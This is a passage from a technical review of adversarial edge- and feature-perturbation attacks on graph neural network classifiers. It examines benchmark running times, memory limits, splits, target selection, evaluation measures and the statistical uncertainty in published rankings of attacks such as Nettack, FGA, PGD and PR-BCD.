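The leaderboards rank attacks and defences against each other. To score an attack, GRB sorts the victim models' accuracies under that attack from highest to lowest and gives the accuracy in position i a weight proportional to 1/i². With ten victims, the most robust one gets 65 per cent of the weight and the next gets 16 per cent. A lower score means a stronger attack. This weighting favours attacks that work on well-defended models, but adding one very robust defence to the list can change the ranking even if no attack has changed. A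 reported score should therefore include the date and the list of victims.

### Why GRB's "FGSM" and "PGD" are different attacks

In GRB's injection track, "FGSM" and "PGD" both refer to attacks that optimise the features of newly injected nodes. The GRB code for PGD has settings for the number of injected nodes, the edges per node and the limits on features, but none for flipping existing edges. GRB's FGSM takes many small steps, like PGD, whereas the original FGSM takes one. The only difference Zheng and colleagues describe between GRB's FGSM and PGD is the starting values of the features.

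The results are almost identical. The table gives the average accuracy of ten robust models on all of Aminer's test nodes and the running time of each attack. SPEIT won a 2020 competition on attacking graphs, and TDGIA injects nodes one group at a time around weak points in the network.

| Injection attack | Average accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.65% | |
| Random features | 65.75% | 13 s |
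| PGD | 65.86% | 953 s |
| FGSM | 65.87% | 955 s |
| SPEIT | 64.36% | 962 s |
| TDGIA | 60.81% | 4,079 s |

Against these models, PGD and FGSM did no more damage than new nodes with random features. This result concerns injected features, so it does not show that PGD on edges is weak or that FGA and PGD are equally strong. The scores do not belong in the same table as those of edge-flipping attacks.

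In GRB's modification track, FGA flips edges, but "PGD" changes edges at random and then optimises the features of the target nodes. GRB therefore has no equivalent of Xu and colleagues' attack in either track.

### How long the attacks take

Ngo and colleagues timed the attacks on computers with NVIDIA A40 graphics processors. The table gives the total number of seconds for 50 targets.

| Attack | Cora, one flip | Cora, five flips | Pubmed, one flip | Pubmed, five flips |
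|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| FGA | 0.36 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 59.3 |
| GOttack | 8.1 | 21.4 | 154 | 554 |
| SGA | 16.9 | 19.2 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| Nettack | 19.7 | 62.8 | 424 | 1,754 |
| PGD | 110.9 | 95.1 | 4,115 | 3,689 |
| PR-BCD | 159 | 163 | 174 | 173 |

FGA is fast because a single gradient calculation scores every pair of nodes at once, which suits a graphics processor. Each further flip needs another gradient, so the time grows steadily with the budget. Pubmed has more than 50 times as many node pairs as Cora, and FGA took 38 times as long on Pubmed. The totals appear to exclude the time spent training the surrogate, which was 0.73 seconds for FGA on Cora, twice as long as the attack.

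Nettack scores each candidate edge flip individually. On Pubmed, choosing one flip took about 6.5 seconds per target, or a third of a millisecond for each of the 19,716 possible edges. On Cora, each candidate took about a quarter of that time. Pubmed's larger two-step neighbourhoods could explain the difference, since Nettack's work per candidate depends on their size. GOttack was faster because it scores only a shortlist of candidates.

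PGD computes many gradients even when it may make only a few flips, so its running time does not rise with the budget. For one flip, it took about 300 times as long as FGA on both graphs. That ratio is plausible if GAB used the usual 200 steps, because each step also includes a projection that passes over all the node pairs several times. PR-BCD, whose block size does not depend on the graph, was slower than PGD on Cora but about 24 times faster on Pubmed.

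The published running times for PGD are only approximate. A separate breakdown by stage gives 158 seconds per target on Pubmed, or about 7,900 seconds for 50 targets, but the published total is 4,115 seconds. For FGA and Nettack, the breakdown roughly matches the totals.

These times can determine the design of an experiment. Suppose a comparison on Pubmed uses budgets of one to five and repeats everything 15 times. FGA and Nettack are greedy, so they need only the five-flip run, which takes about 15 minutes for FGA and seven hours for Nettack. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, which takes about 80 hours in total. Including poisoning requires retraining the victim model for every target and budget, which adds 3,750 training runs per attack.

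### When memory runs out

FGA and PGD both ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv. The code for FGA stores the adjacency matrix in dense form, with an entry for every pair of nodes including those without an edge, and PGD keeps a variable for every pair as well. For N nodes, one such matrix takes 4N² bytes at the usual precision:

| Graph | One dense matrix |
|---|---|
| Cora | 0.03 GB |
| Pubmed | 1.6 GB |
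| ogbn-arxiv | 115 GB |

The graphics processors had 44 GB of memory. PGD also stores the flips, their gradient and the altered graph, so it holds at least four matrices of this size. On the same hardware, it would run out of memory at roughly 50,000 nodes.

Ngo and colleagues report memory use of about 415 MB for PGD on both Cora and Pubmed, which does not fit this explanation because a single dense matrix for Pubmed is almost four times that size. The calculation above is a better guide for planning.

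Nettack fit in memory on ogbn-arxiv, but it took about 21 minutes per target for one flip, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. SGA took about half a second per target because it works only on a small subgraph.

For direct attacks, the memory limit comes more from the code than from the method. A direct attack on one node in ogbn-arxiv has 169,342 possible flips, which take up less than a megabyte. A version of FGA or PGD that stored only those entries, and kept the rest of the graph as a list of edges, could run on far larger graphs. Global attacks can't save memory this way, so PR-BCD remains the practical choice for them. Its PyTorch Geometric implementation stops with an error if the block is not larger than the budget, and checks the number of flips at the end.

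### Checking an installation

A few short tests catch most errors before the expensive runs begin.

1. Print the number of nodes, edges and features after loading, and compare them with the version of the dataset in the published experiment.
2. Train a GCN on the clean graph. With 20 labels per class on Cora, its accuracy should be about 81 per cent. A much lower figure points to a problem with the data or the training.
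3. Run the attack on the five-node graph from earlier sections, using a linear model with weights of ½ for class A and −½ for class B. The margin of t should start at 1.125, and Nettack's first flip should lower it to 0.640, with its degree test switched off. A starting margin of 1.150 means the code averages over the neighbours only once.
4. Compare the graph before and after an attack. Count the changed pairs, check that the matrix is still symmetric and confirm that the features are unchanged. In GreatX, call the reset function before each target, because the next attack might otherwise start from an altered graph.
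5. Reproduce one published attack score with the same dataset, split, loss and budget.

For the last test, PGD with cross-entropy and a budget of 5 per cent of the edges should raise a GCN's error rate on Cora from about 18 to 28 per cent, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. For GreatX's default loss, a closer comparison is Geisler and colleagues' result for the tanh margin on Cora ML, where a budget of 10 per cent lowered accuracy from 82.7 to 66.2 per cent. For GRB, a GCN with layer normalisation should be 66.2 per cent accurate on Aminer's full test set without an attack, and about 60.4 per cent accurate under TDGIA.

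For single targets, GAB's results on Cora with one flip and no retraining are a useful reference. The GCN misclassified 27.9 per cent of the targets under FGA, 29.3 per cent under PGD and 29.6 per cent under Nettack. These are averages over 15 runs with a standard deviation of about four or five percentage points, so 25 or 34 per cent in a single run would be normal. A result of 5 per cent would be a reason to check first whether the attack received the right target and whether the victim model received the altered graph.

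## Victim models, splits, target nodes and measures

Two experimenters can use the same attack, graph and budget and still report very different scores, because they trained the victim differently, attacked different nodes or counted the results in another way. Ngo and colleagues use this procedure for each attack and budget:

1. Divide the nodes at random into 10 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 80 per cent for testing. Repeat this to get five splits, and use the same five for every model.
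2. On each split, choose the victim's settings by its accuracy on the validation nodes of the clean graph (model selection). Choose the surrogate's settings in the same way.
3. Train the victim three times per split with those settings, which gives 15 trained victims.
4. For each trained victim, choose 50 targets from the test nodes that it classifies correctly.
5. Attack each target separately and record the victim's prediction on the altered graph. This gives the evasion score.
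6. Retrain the victim on the altered graph with the same settings and record its prediction again. This gives the poisoning score.
7. Average each score over all 750 attacks.

Two lines of the printed pseudocode need correcting before reuse. The scoring step counts correct predictions instead of errors, and the model selection step passes the test nodes to the training function, which could let their labels influence when training stops. The second error is probably a misprint, since according to the text, selection uses only the training and validation nodes.

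Choosing the targets after training, from nodes that the victim classifies correctly, means that every error in the evasion score comes from the attack. Zügner and colleagues instead chose nodes that their surrogate classified correctly. Their GCN already misclassified 10 per cent of the Cora-ML targets on the clean graph, so Nettack accounts for only about 89 of the 99 per cent misclassified after the attack.

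Model selection on the clean graph is realistic for evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the victim's owner never sees the clean graph and has to choose the model's settings on the altered one. A few flips at one target will rarely change that choice, but a global attack might.

Ngo and colleagues found that the papers introducing these attacks followed few of these steps:

| Attack | Splits | Victim's settings | Targets |
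|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Five | Tuning unclear | 40, by margin and at random |
| FGA | Unclear | Tuning unclear | Random within each class |
| SGA | Unclear | Tuning unclear | Random |
| PGD | Five | Tuning unclear | All test nodes |
| PR-BCD | Three | Fixed | Similar to Nettack |
| GOttack | One | Fixed | Same as Nettack |

Their criticism of Nettack is partly wrong. They write that its evaluation used only a GCN, but the evaluation also included CLN and DeepWalk, as another of their tables shows.

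### Why one split is not enough

A split determines which labels the victim learns from and which nodes can be targets. Shchur and colleagues measured its effect on clean accuracy by training several models on the split that most papers used, then on another random split of the same size. The table shows three of the models, including MoNet, a GNN that learns the shape of its averaging filter.

| Model | Cora, usual split | Cora, another split | Pubmed, usual split | Pubmed, another split |
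|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| Graph attention network | 82.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% |

The GCN moved from last of the three to first on Cora, and from first to joint last on Pubmed, where it lost 9.5 percentage points. Over 100 splits of Cora, the three averages were within half a point of each other, so any of the three could have come first on a single split.

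Repeating the training on one split does not reveal this problem. On the usual Pubmed split, the GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between training runs. Over 100 splits, with 20 runs on each, the standard deviation was 2.9 points. These results are for classifiers, but an attack's score depends on a trained classifier, so it should vary at least as much.

The benchmark's results for ogbn-arxiv come from a single split. SGA made a GCN misclassify 58.67 per cent of the targets with five flips, and the standard deviation over three training runs was only 1.15 points. Because that standard deviation leaves out variation between splits, it does not make the result more certain than those on Cora, where the spreads are wider.

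### What tuning the victim changes

For a GCN victim, Ngo and colleagues try 2,187 combinations of settings on every split. The settings include the number of layers (two to four) and the way neighbours' features are combined (sum, mean or maximum). The benchmark's "GCN" can therefore differ from the standard two-layer model, and from one split to the next. A comparison should list the selected settings.

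The selection is noisy because each combination gets one training run per split and a tenth of Cora is only about 250 to 270 validation nodes. At 82 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 2.4 points. Many combinations will be too close in accuracy to separate, and the one selected may be more or less robust than another that is just as accurate.

To measure the effect of tuning, Ngo and colleagues repeated the attacks on victims with fixed settings. The scores changed by an average of 5.2 points, up or down. The largest changes were for the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which usually sums neighbours' features instead of averaging them. Under poisoning, SGA scored an average of 15.27 points higher against a tuned GIN than against a fixed one on Cora and Citeseer, at budgets of one to five. On Pubmed the difference was about 6.3 points.

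The next table gives misclassification rates for GIN on Cora after five flips and retraining. The first column of figures is the published score for the tuned victim minus the published difference.

| Attack | Fixed settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| Nettack | 66.1% | 71.9% |
| SGA | 48.5% | 69.3% |
| PR-BCD | 56.1% | 66.8% |
| GOttack | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| PGD | 44.9% | 54.8% |
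| L1D-RND | 60.0% | 45.3% |

L1D-RND, the random control that joins targets to well-connected nodes, drops from second place to last, possibly because tuning replaced the sum with a mean or maximum in some victim models. That would stop a neighbour with very large values from outweighing the others. Ngo and colleagues do not test this explanation.

SGA's change of 20.8 points is too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences could be. Tuned victims were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but tuning made GraphSAGE more robust on Pubmed, so an experimenter cannot correct old results by a fixed amount. Testing both a tuned victim and a standard two-layer GCN would keep the experiment realistic and allow comparison with older papers.

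### Which nodes to attack

Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes per split: the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. Many later papers copied this rule. The benchmark has 50 targets. It keeps both margin groups, reduces the random group to ten, and adds the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest.

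Including the degree groups lowered the attacks' scores by 9.8 points on average. Scores fell by about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed. The drop was 26.9 points for PGD against a GCN on Pubmed with three flips and no retraining.

The choice of targets can also change how the attacks rank. This table shows results for a GCN on Cora with one flip and no retraining. The scores without the degree groups again come from the published differences.

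| Attack | Without degree groups | With degree groups |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 43.0% | 32.1% |
| PGD | 41.0% | 29.3% |
| FGA | 39.8% | 27.9% |
| GOttack | 39.5% | 28.5% |
| Nettack | 36.8% | 29.6% |
| SGA | 36.3% | 26.3% |
| L1D-RND | 16.5% | 13.2% |

Nettack ranks fifth without the degree groups and second with them. The gaps are small, so some of the difference in rank may be chance, but if a paper printed only one column, readers' impression of Nettack would depend on which one it was.

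Neither rule estimates how many nodes in the whole graph an attacker could get misclassified. Low-margin nodes make up a fifth of the benchmark's targets, whatever their share of the graph. If one flip per node is enough to get all ten misclassified, every attack gets the same 20 percentage points from them, and the attacks can differ only on the other 40 targets. Reporting each group separately avoids this problem, and a large random sample would give an estimate for the whole graph.

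Both rules leave details to the experimenter. Many nodes in a citation graph have only one neighbour, so the "ten lowest-degree nodes" depend on how the program breaks ties. A node can also qualify for two groups, such as low degree and low margin, and the program must then count it twice or find a replacement. Saving the list of targets lets others repeat the experiment on the same nodes.

### High-degree nodes

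In the benchmark, high-degree nodes were hard to attack even when the victim had no defence. Ngo and colleagues report misclassification rates between 0.05 and 0.28 for these nodes on the citation graphs after retraining. The gap between high-degree and low-degree nodes was even wider for feature attacks, which succeeded on 11.9 per cent of high-degree nodes and 94.9 per cent of low-degree ones.

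Zügner and colleagues found almost no such resistance:

| Degree of target | Correct before the attack | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11 to 20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21 to 100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Over 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

The budget is the most obvious reason for the disagreement. Nettack's budget was the target's degree plus two, which is always enough to outvote the neighbourhood under the simple vote described earlier. The benchmark allowed at most five flips, which is enough only for targets of degree 3 or lower.

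The benchmark's rates by degree broadly fit this explanation. The table below averages the rates for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over four undefended models, without retraining. Ngo and colleagues do not state the budget for these rates, so the last column assumes the maximum of five.

| Degree | Cora | Citeseer | Five flips as a share of degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 167% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% | 100% |
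| 5 | 61% | 47% | 71% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% | 42% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% | 29% |

The decline is uneven. On Cora, the rate rises again to 47 per cent at degree 12, but the standard deviation is 41 points, so this figure probably depends on very few nodes.

The budget cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies. At degrees 1 to 3, five flips are at least as many as Nettack's rule allows, yet 12 to 29 per cent of the benchmark's targets survived, compared with 0.3 per cent in Nettack's lowest degree range. The benchmark's figures include weaker attacks and victims other than a GCN, and its attacks changed only edges, whereas Nettack could also change features. Some of Nettack's low-degree targets were already misclassified before the attack.

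Both findings can therefore be true. An attacker can usually get even a high-degree node misclassified with a budget that matches the size of its neighbourhood, but usually not with only a few edge flips. Running the same attack on the same high-degree targets twice, once with five flips and once with degree plus two, would measure how much of the difference is due to the budget.

### Four measures and when they disagree

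The misclassification rate is the easiest measure to interpret for individual target nodes, provided the victim model classified them all correctly before the attack. Some papers, including one by Zügner and colleagues, instead report the share still classified correctly.

For global attacks, the usual measure is the accuracy drop, which is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy after the attack. Suppose a model classifies 820 of 1,000 test nodes correctly, and an attack makes 100 of those wrong but happens to correct 20 others. Accuracy falls from 82 to 74 per cent, a drop of 8 points. The misclassification rate after the attack is 26 per cent, and the attack reversed 12.2 per cent of the correct predictions. All three figures describe the same result, so researchers have to name the measure they use.

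Percentage points and relative changes are also easy to confuse. Ngo and colleagues describe Nettack's rise from 27.76 per cent under evasion to 32.48 per cent under poisoning as a 4.72 per cent relative increase, but it is a rise of 4.72 percentage points, or a relative increase of 17 per cent. Elsewhere they report a relative decrease of 471 per cent, which is impossible for a rate that cannot fall below zero. They divided by the smaller number instead of the larger one, and the correct figure is about 83 per cent.

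The average margin reflects how far an attack moved every target, including those that did not change class, so it can rank attacks in the opposite order from the misclassification rate. Suppose four targets have clean margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. One attack lowers all four to 0.05, which gives an average of 0.05. Another lowers the first two to −0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives an average of 0.375 and two errors. The first attack ranks higher by average margin, although it causes no errors. The margin is mainly useful for comparing attacks that fool the same number of targets.

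The fourth measure is the number of flips needed to change the prediction. In their 2024 study of robustness, Wu and colleagues similarly define an attack as the smallest change to the graph that gives a different prediction. If the original prediction was wrong, that change might correct it, so the measure makes sense only for targets the model classifies correctly before the attack.

A greedy attack can also overstate the number of flips needed. In the five-node graph, Nettack uses four flips to get t misclassified, although three would be enough. Its count is therefore an upper bound on the minimum number of flips needed to get the target misclassified.

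The average number of flips is hard to interpret when some attacks fail, because the experimenter has to choose how many flips a failure counts as. Suppose one attack fools nine of ten targets with one flip each but never fools the tenth, while another fools all ten with three flips each. The second attack averages 3.0 flips. The first averages 1.4 if a failure counts as five flips, 2.9 if it counts as 20, as in Chen and colleagues' FGA experiment, and 3.9 if it counts as 30, so the choice can change which attack looks better. The misclassification rate at each budget shows the same trade-off without requiring a value for failures.

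### How certain is a difference between two attacks?

On Cora, with one flip and no retraining, PR-BCD made the GCN misclassify 32.13 per cent of the targets and Nettack 29.60 per cent. The standard deviations over the 15 runs were 3.50 and 5.19 points. PR-BCD succeeded in 241 of 750 attacks and Nettack in 222, a difference of about 1.3 targets per run.

Treating the 15 runs as independent gives the most favourable calculation. Dividing each standard deviation by √15 gives standard errors of 0.90 and 1.34 points, and the standard error of the difference is

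√(0.90² + 1.34²) ≈ 1.62.

The difference of 2.53 points then has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.8 to 5.9, which includes zero, so we cannot tell from these data which attack is stronger. After retraining, the order reverses, with Nettack at 33.47 per cent and PR-BCD at 32.80 per cent.

The true uncertainty is probably larger because the runs are not independent. Three runs on the same split share their training labels, their tuned settings and probably many of their targets. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of runs on the same split, the 15 runs contain about as much information as

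15 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. That is 7.5 runs if ρ is 0.5, and only five if ρ is 1. With five, the confidence interval would widen to roughly −4 to 9 points. Even different splits overlap, since each puts 80 per cent of the same graph into its test set.

Shchur and colleagues average repeated runs within each split before comparing models. They warn that standard deviations describe these scores poorly because the scores are not normally distributed. In their tests on Amazon Photo, for example, the graph attention network usually did well but scored below 40 per cent in 138 of 2,000 runs.

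Mixed units can hide the uncertainty. The benchmark's summary table prints PR-BCD's score as 32.13 ± 0.04, with the rate in per cent but the spread as a fraction, so 0.04 means 4 percentage points. A reader who took it as 0.04 points would think a lead of 2.53 points was decisive. The same table prints the spreads for a defended model in points, which makes this mistake easier. With 50 targets, each run's score moves in steps of 2 points, so 15 runs cannot have a standard deviation of 0.04 points. The benchmark also labels a column of its rates by degree "%", although the column contains fractions such as 0.88.

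### Pairing the attacks

A better comparison gives both attacks the same trained victims and the same targets, then looks at the targets on which they disagree. This removes the variation that comes from some victims and targets being easier than others. The published totals, 241 and 222, are compatible with very different patterns of disagreement:

| Outcome | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 221 | 141 |
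| Only PR-BCD succeeds | 20 | 100 |
| Only Nettack succeeds | 1 | 81 |
| Neither succeeds | 508 | 428 |

In case 1, PR-BCD wins 20 of the 21 disagreements, which would almost never happen if the attacks were equally good. In case 2, it wins 100 of 181, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. Average rates don't show the difference between these cases, so experimenters should publish the result for every target.

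Even this calculation is too optimistic if it treats all 750 attacks as independent, since the same paper can be a target in several runs. A more cautious method is to subtract Nettack's successes from PR-BCD's within each split and compare the five differences. But if the two attacks were equally good, one of them would still win all five splits in 2 of 32 cases, or 6.25 per cent of the time, so counting wins by split cannot reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, however large the wins are. With ten splits, one attack would win them all by chance only 0.2 per cent of the time.

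Using more splits need not take more computation. The benchmark tries 2,187 combinations on each of five splits, so tuning one victim model on one graph takes 10,935 training runs. Trying 729 combinations on each of 15 splits takes the same number. Training the victim once per split instead of three times then keeps the number of attacks at 750.

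## How the attacks rank under common rules

The strongest attack depends on the graph. In a benchmark of 453,461 training runs, Ngo and colleagues tested six attacks and their random control, L1D-RND, against four undefended models on six graphs. Nettack did the most damage on the three homophilic graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and the least on the two heterophilic ones (Squirrel and Chameleon), where FGA did the most. The table gives each method's rank among the seven (1 is best), averaged over all victim models, budgets of one to five flips, and scores before and after retraining.

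| Method | Homophilic graphs | Heterophilic graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 6.98 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.88 |
| GOttack | 3.35 | 5.86 |
| PR-BCD | 3.88 | 2.88 |
| SGA | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| PGD | 5.35 | 3.42 |
| L1D-RND | 6.27 | 3.14 |

Both columns show averages of the ranks in Ngo and colleagues' detailed results. The paper's text gives heterophilic ranks of 5.48 for Nettack and 2.33 for L1D-RND, which do not match its own tables.

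### Homophilic graphs

With one flip and no retraining, PR-BCD had the highest score in 4 of the 12 combinations of graph and victim, and several other methods shared the rest. Ngo and colleagues count Nettack as the winner in 36 of the 48 settings with two to five flips. The next table gives misclassification rates on Cora with two flips and no retraining. PNA (principal neighbourhood aggregation) is a GNN that combines several ways of summarising a node's neighbours.

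| Victim | Nettack | PR-BCD | PGD | FGA | L1D-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 49.6% | 53.9% | 48.0% | 46.1% | 22.5% |
| GIN | 45.2% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 31.1% | 37.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 41.9% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| PNA | 49.9% | 43.1% | 40.3% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

Nettack should do best with one flip, because it tries every allowed flip and picks the one that works best against its surrogate model. Yet it leads only with larger budgets, perhaps partly because the other attacks gain less from extra flips. Against a GCN on Pubmed, PGD rose from 34.1 per cent with one flip to 44.9 per cent with five, while Nettack rose from 33.7 to 58.7. PGD's random draws can leave part of the budget unused, which would produce this pattern, but nobody has checked how many flips it made in these runs.

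PR-BCD beat Nettack at every budget when the victim was a GCN and the graph was Cora or Citeseer. The obvious explanation is that PR-BCD chooses its flips using a GCN, so its surrogate closely matches the victim, and it lost this lead against the other three victims. The match did not help on Pubmed, where PR-BCD scored 36.5 per cent against a GCN with two flips, compared with 55.7 per cent for Nettack. Graph size may matter here, because if PR-BCD drew its random blocks from all pairs of nodes, only about one pair in 1,350 would involve the target on Cora, and about one in 9,900 on Pubmed. Sampling only pairs that include the target would test this.

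Average ranks can make small differences look large. Against a GCN on Cora with five flips, FGA scored 64.7 per cent, Nettack 63.7, GOttack 62.1, SGA 60.7 and PGD 59.2. A fifth of the targets are the graph's best-connected nodes, which rarely change class after five flips, and this limits how high any attack can score. The gaps are wider for other victim models. Against GraphSAGE with the same budget, Nettack scored 63.7 per cent, FGA 55.3 and PR-BCD 51.1.

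GOttack, one of the newer attacks, ranked behind Nettack for every victim on these graphs, before and after retraining. Most of the benchmark's researchers also developed GOttack, so they had no obvious motive to understate its performance.

### When a random control wins

L1D-RND came last in every homophilic setting with a GCN victim. Its added edges lead to well-connected nodes, and a GCN gives such neighbours little weight. But it ranked second of the seven methods against PNA before retraining. It also beat FGA on Cora with two flips against every victim except the GCN, as the table above shows.

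Random changes scored 36.3 per cent against GIN and 34.4 against GraphSAGE, while FGA scored 31.1 against both. For these victims and this budget, FGA's flips, planned on a GCN surrogate, were no better than changing the target's edges at random. Random changes were still a weaker attack than Nettack, which did more damage to both models. A new attack could therefore beat FGA here without using any useful information about the victim.

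Testing FGA's flips on its own surrogate would help explain this result. If the flips work there, they failed to transfer to the victim. If they don't, the attack probably has a bug or a bad setting. The result also changes after retraining, when FGA scored 46.3 per cent against GIN and the control scored 38.0.

The control's one-flip scores need more caution. Against PNA, the control beat all six attacks on all three homophilic graphs, scoring 39.3 per cent on Pubmed. With two flips, its Pubmed score fell to 18.3 per cent and the score for plain random changes fell from 33.7 to 13.5 per cent, although extra random changes should not halve the number of errors.

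One possible cause, suggested by the spread between runs, is that the program reset its random seed before each target. Against a GCN on Squirrel, the control with one flip made the model misclassify an average of 24.9 per cent of targets, with a standard deviation of 33.1 points over 15 runs. The control decides at random whether to add or delete an edge for each target, so runs of 50 targets should give similar results. The wide spread would fit if about six runs added an edge for every target, causing some 60 per cent to be misclassified, and the other nine deleted an edge every time, with almost no effect. This is inferred from the published averages, and the code or the saved graphs could settle it.

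### The reversal on heterophilic graphs

The table shows misclassification rates for a GCN without retraining.

| Method | Squirrel, one flip | Squirrel, five flips | Chameleon, one flip | Chameleon, five flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 69.9% | 73.1% | 58.0% | 73.5% |
| FGA | 62.4% | 71.6% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| SGA | 52.0% | 66.8% | 45.5% | 55.3% |
| PGD | 47.7% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| L1D-RND | 24.9% | 71.5% | 21.9% | 66.5% |
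| GOttack | 13.3% | 13.6% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| Nettack | 1.9% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.3% |

PR-BCD outranks FGA when the victim is a GCN, so FGA's overall lead on these graphs comes from GIN and GraphSAGE. Most of FGA's damage comes from the first flip. Across all methods and victims, one flip caused an average of 34.0 per cent of targets to be misclassified on the heterophilic graphs and 27.8 per cent on the homophilic ones. Five flips raised these averages to 46.9 and 52.2 per cent, reversing the order. The averages for the two kinds of graph cover different victims because PNA exceeded the time limit on both heterophilic graphs and GIN exceeded it on Squirrel.

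Ngo and colleagues do not explain why Nettack fails here. Several explanations seem plausible at first but do not fit the results:

- **Nettack's degree test.** The test could in principle reject the best flips. But a single flip on a graph of this size changes the test statistic by about 0.0001, far below the threshold of 0.004.
- **The linear surrogate.** Nettack plans on a model without the ReLU, which might describe the victim badly. SGA's surrogate is also linear, and SGA scored 52.0 per cent on Squirrel with one flip.
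- **Too few same-class edges to exploit.** In their 2024 study of robustness, Wu and colleagues cite a finding that attacks succeed mainly by making a graph more heterogeneous. Squirrel and Chameleon already have mostly cross-class edges, so an attacker has less to gain. This would weaken every attack, however, and most of them did very well.
- **Duplicate nodes.** A model that recognises a node by its exact list of neighbours could fail after any change to that list. Nettack's flips change the list too, yet the GCN kept classifying nearly all of its targets correctly.

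A preference for poorly connected neighbours better fits the failure of the two attacks that failed, Nettack and GOttack. Nettack's formula favours new neighbours with few edges, and GOttack's shortlist favours nodes in outer positions, which also tend to have few edges. L1D-RND instead joins the target to a well-connected node, and it reached 64.5 per cent on Squirrel with two flips. If the inference about its random seed is right, one such edge is enough for most targets.

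An ordinary GCN should not react this strongly to one edge. A typical node in Chameleon has about 32 neighbours, and a new neighbour with one other edge would get a weight of only 0.036 in the two-layer formula. By that calculation, the scores of 60 or 70 per cent are more surprising than Nettack's 3 per cent. However, the benchmark's tuned GCN victims can use a maximum instead of a sum, in which case one neighbour with extreme values could change the result for the whole neighbourhood. Nettack would not search for such a neighbour because its formula assumes a weighted sum.

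This explanation is conjecture. FGA plans its flips on a GCN that uses sums, and it is unclear why it would find the right neighbours using gradients when Nettack does not find them using exact scores. The cause could also be a bug in code that Nettack and GOttack share. Ten of the 50 targets in each run have the lowest margins among correctly classified nodes, yet with five flips Nettack changed the GCN's prediction for only about one target in 50 on Squirrel and three in 50 on Chameleon.

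Measuring how often Nettack's flips fool its own surrogate would help narrow down the cause. A high rate would suggest a mismatch between surrogate and victim, while a low rate would suggest a problem with the search, the surrogate or the code. It would also help to know the degree of every neighbour that each attack adds. Until someone reports these measurements, the result is weak evidence that heterophily itself makes Nettack fail. Both heterophilic graphs are also much denser than the homophilic ones, so density could be responsible instead.

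### What retraining adds

Retraining raised Nettack's average one-flip score on the homophilic graphs by 4.72 points. The increase, averaged over the four victims, varied from graph to graph.

| Graph | Nettack before | Nettack after | L1D-RND before | L1D-RND after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7% | 32.6% | 20.6% | 23.5% |
| Citeseer | 26.1% | 34.8% | 22.6% | 25.1% |
| Pubmed | 31.0% | 30.1% | 18.4% | 18.5% |

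Some of the rise probably comes from the noise that retraining adds for low-margin targets. The control's scores also rose on the same two graphs and stayed level on Pubmed, which supports this explanation. Pubmed has nearly 2,000 labelled training nodes and Cora has fewer than 300, so a retrained model should change less on Pubmed.

Nettack's scores rose more than the control's, perhaps because its flips leave more targets just short of the decision boundary. The benchmark has no scores for models retrained on the clean graph, which would separate the two effects. With five flips against a GCN on Cora, retraining barely changed Nettack's score, which went from 63.7 to 63.1 per cent.

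### The larger citation graph

Only SGA, PR-BCD and the control produced full results on ogbn-arxiv, and only against a GCN and GraphSAGE. The table gives misclassification rates before retraining.

| Method | GCN, one flip | GCN, five flips | GraphSAGE, one flip | GraphSAGE, five flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| L1D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

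SGA ranked first at every budget, before and after retraining. Its margins are large enough to be convincing even though each score comes from three runs on one split. The ranking excludes Nettack, FGA and PGD, which ran out of time or memory.

PR-BCD did worse than the control against GraphSAGE at every budget of two or more flips. If it sampled from the whole graph, as suggested above for Pubmed, the problem would be much worse here, because a block of ten million random pairs would contain only about 118 that involve the target. SGA avoids this by working on a small subgraph around the target. PR-BCD's score may therefore be due more to how Ngo and colleagues set it up for single targets than to any limit of the method.

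### Feature attacks with suspicious scores

Ngo and colleagues also ran versions of five attacks that were supposed to change only node features. Nettack and FGA again ranked first and second. However, the scores are almost the same as those for edge attacks, for example when Nettack attacks a GCN on Cora without retraining.

| Flips | Edge attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.60% | 29.33% |
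| 2 | 49.60% | 49.87% |
| 3 | 56.80% | 57.07% |
| 4 | 62.13% | 62.13% |
| 5 | 63.73% | 63.33% |

If the feature runs followed the usual procedure, each score covers 750 attacks and the two columns never differ by more than three attacks. Changing one word among 1,433 should do much less than adding a neighbour with a whole list of words, and it did less in the original Nettack experiments.

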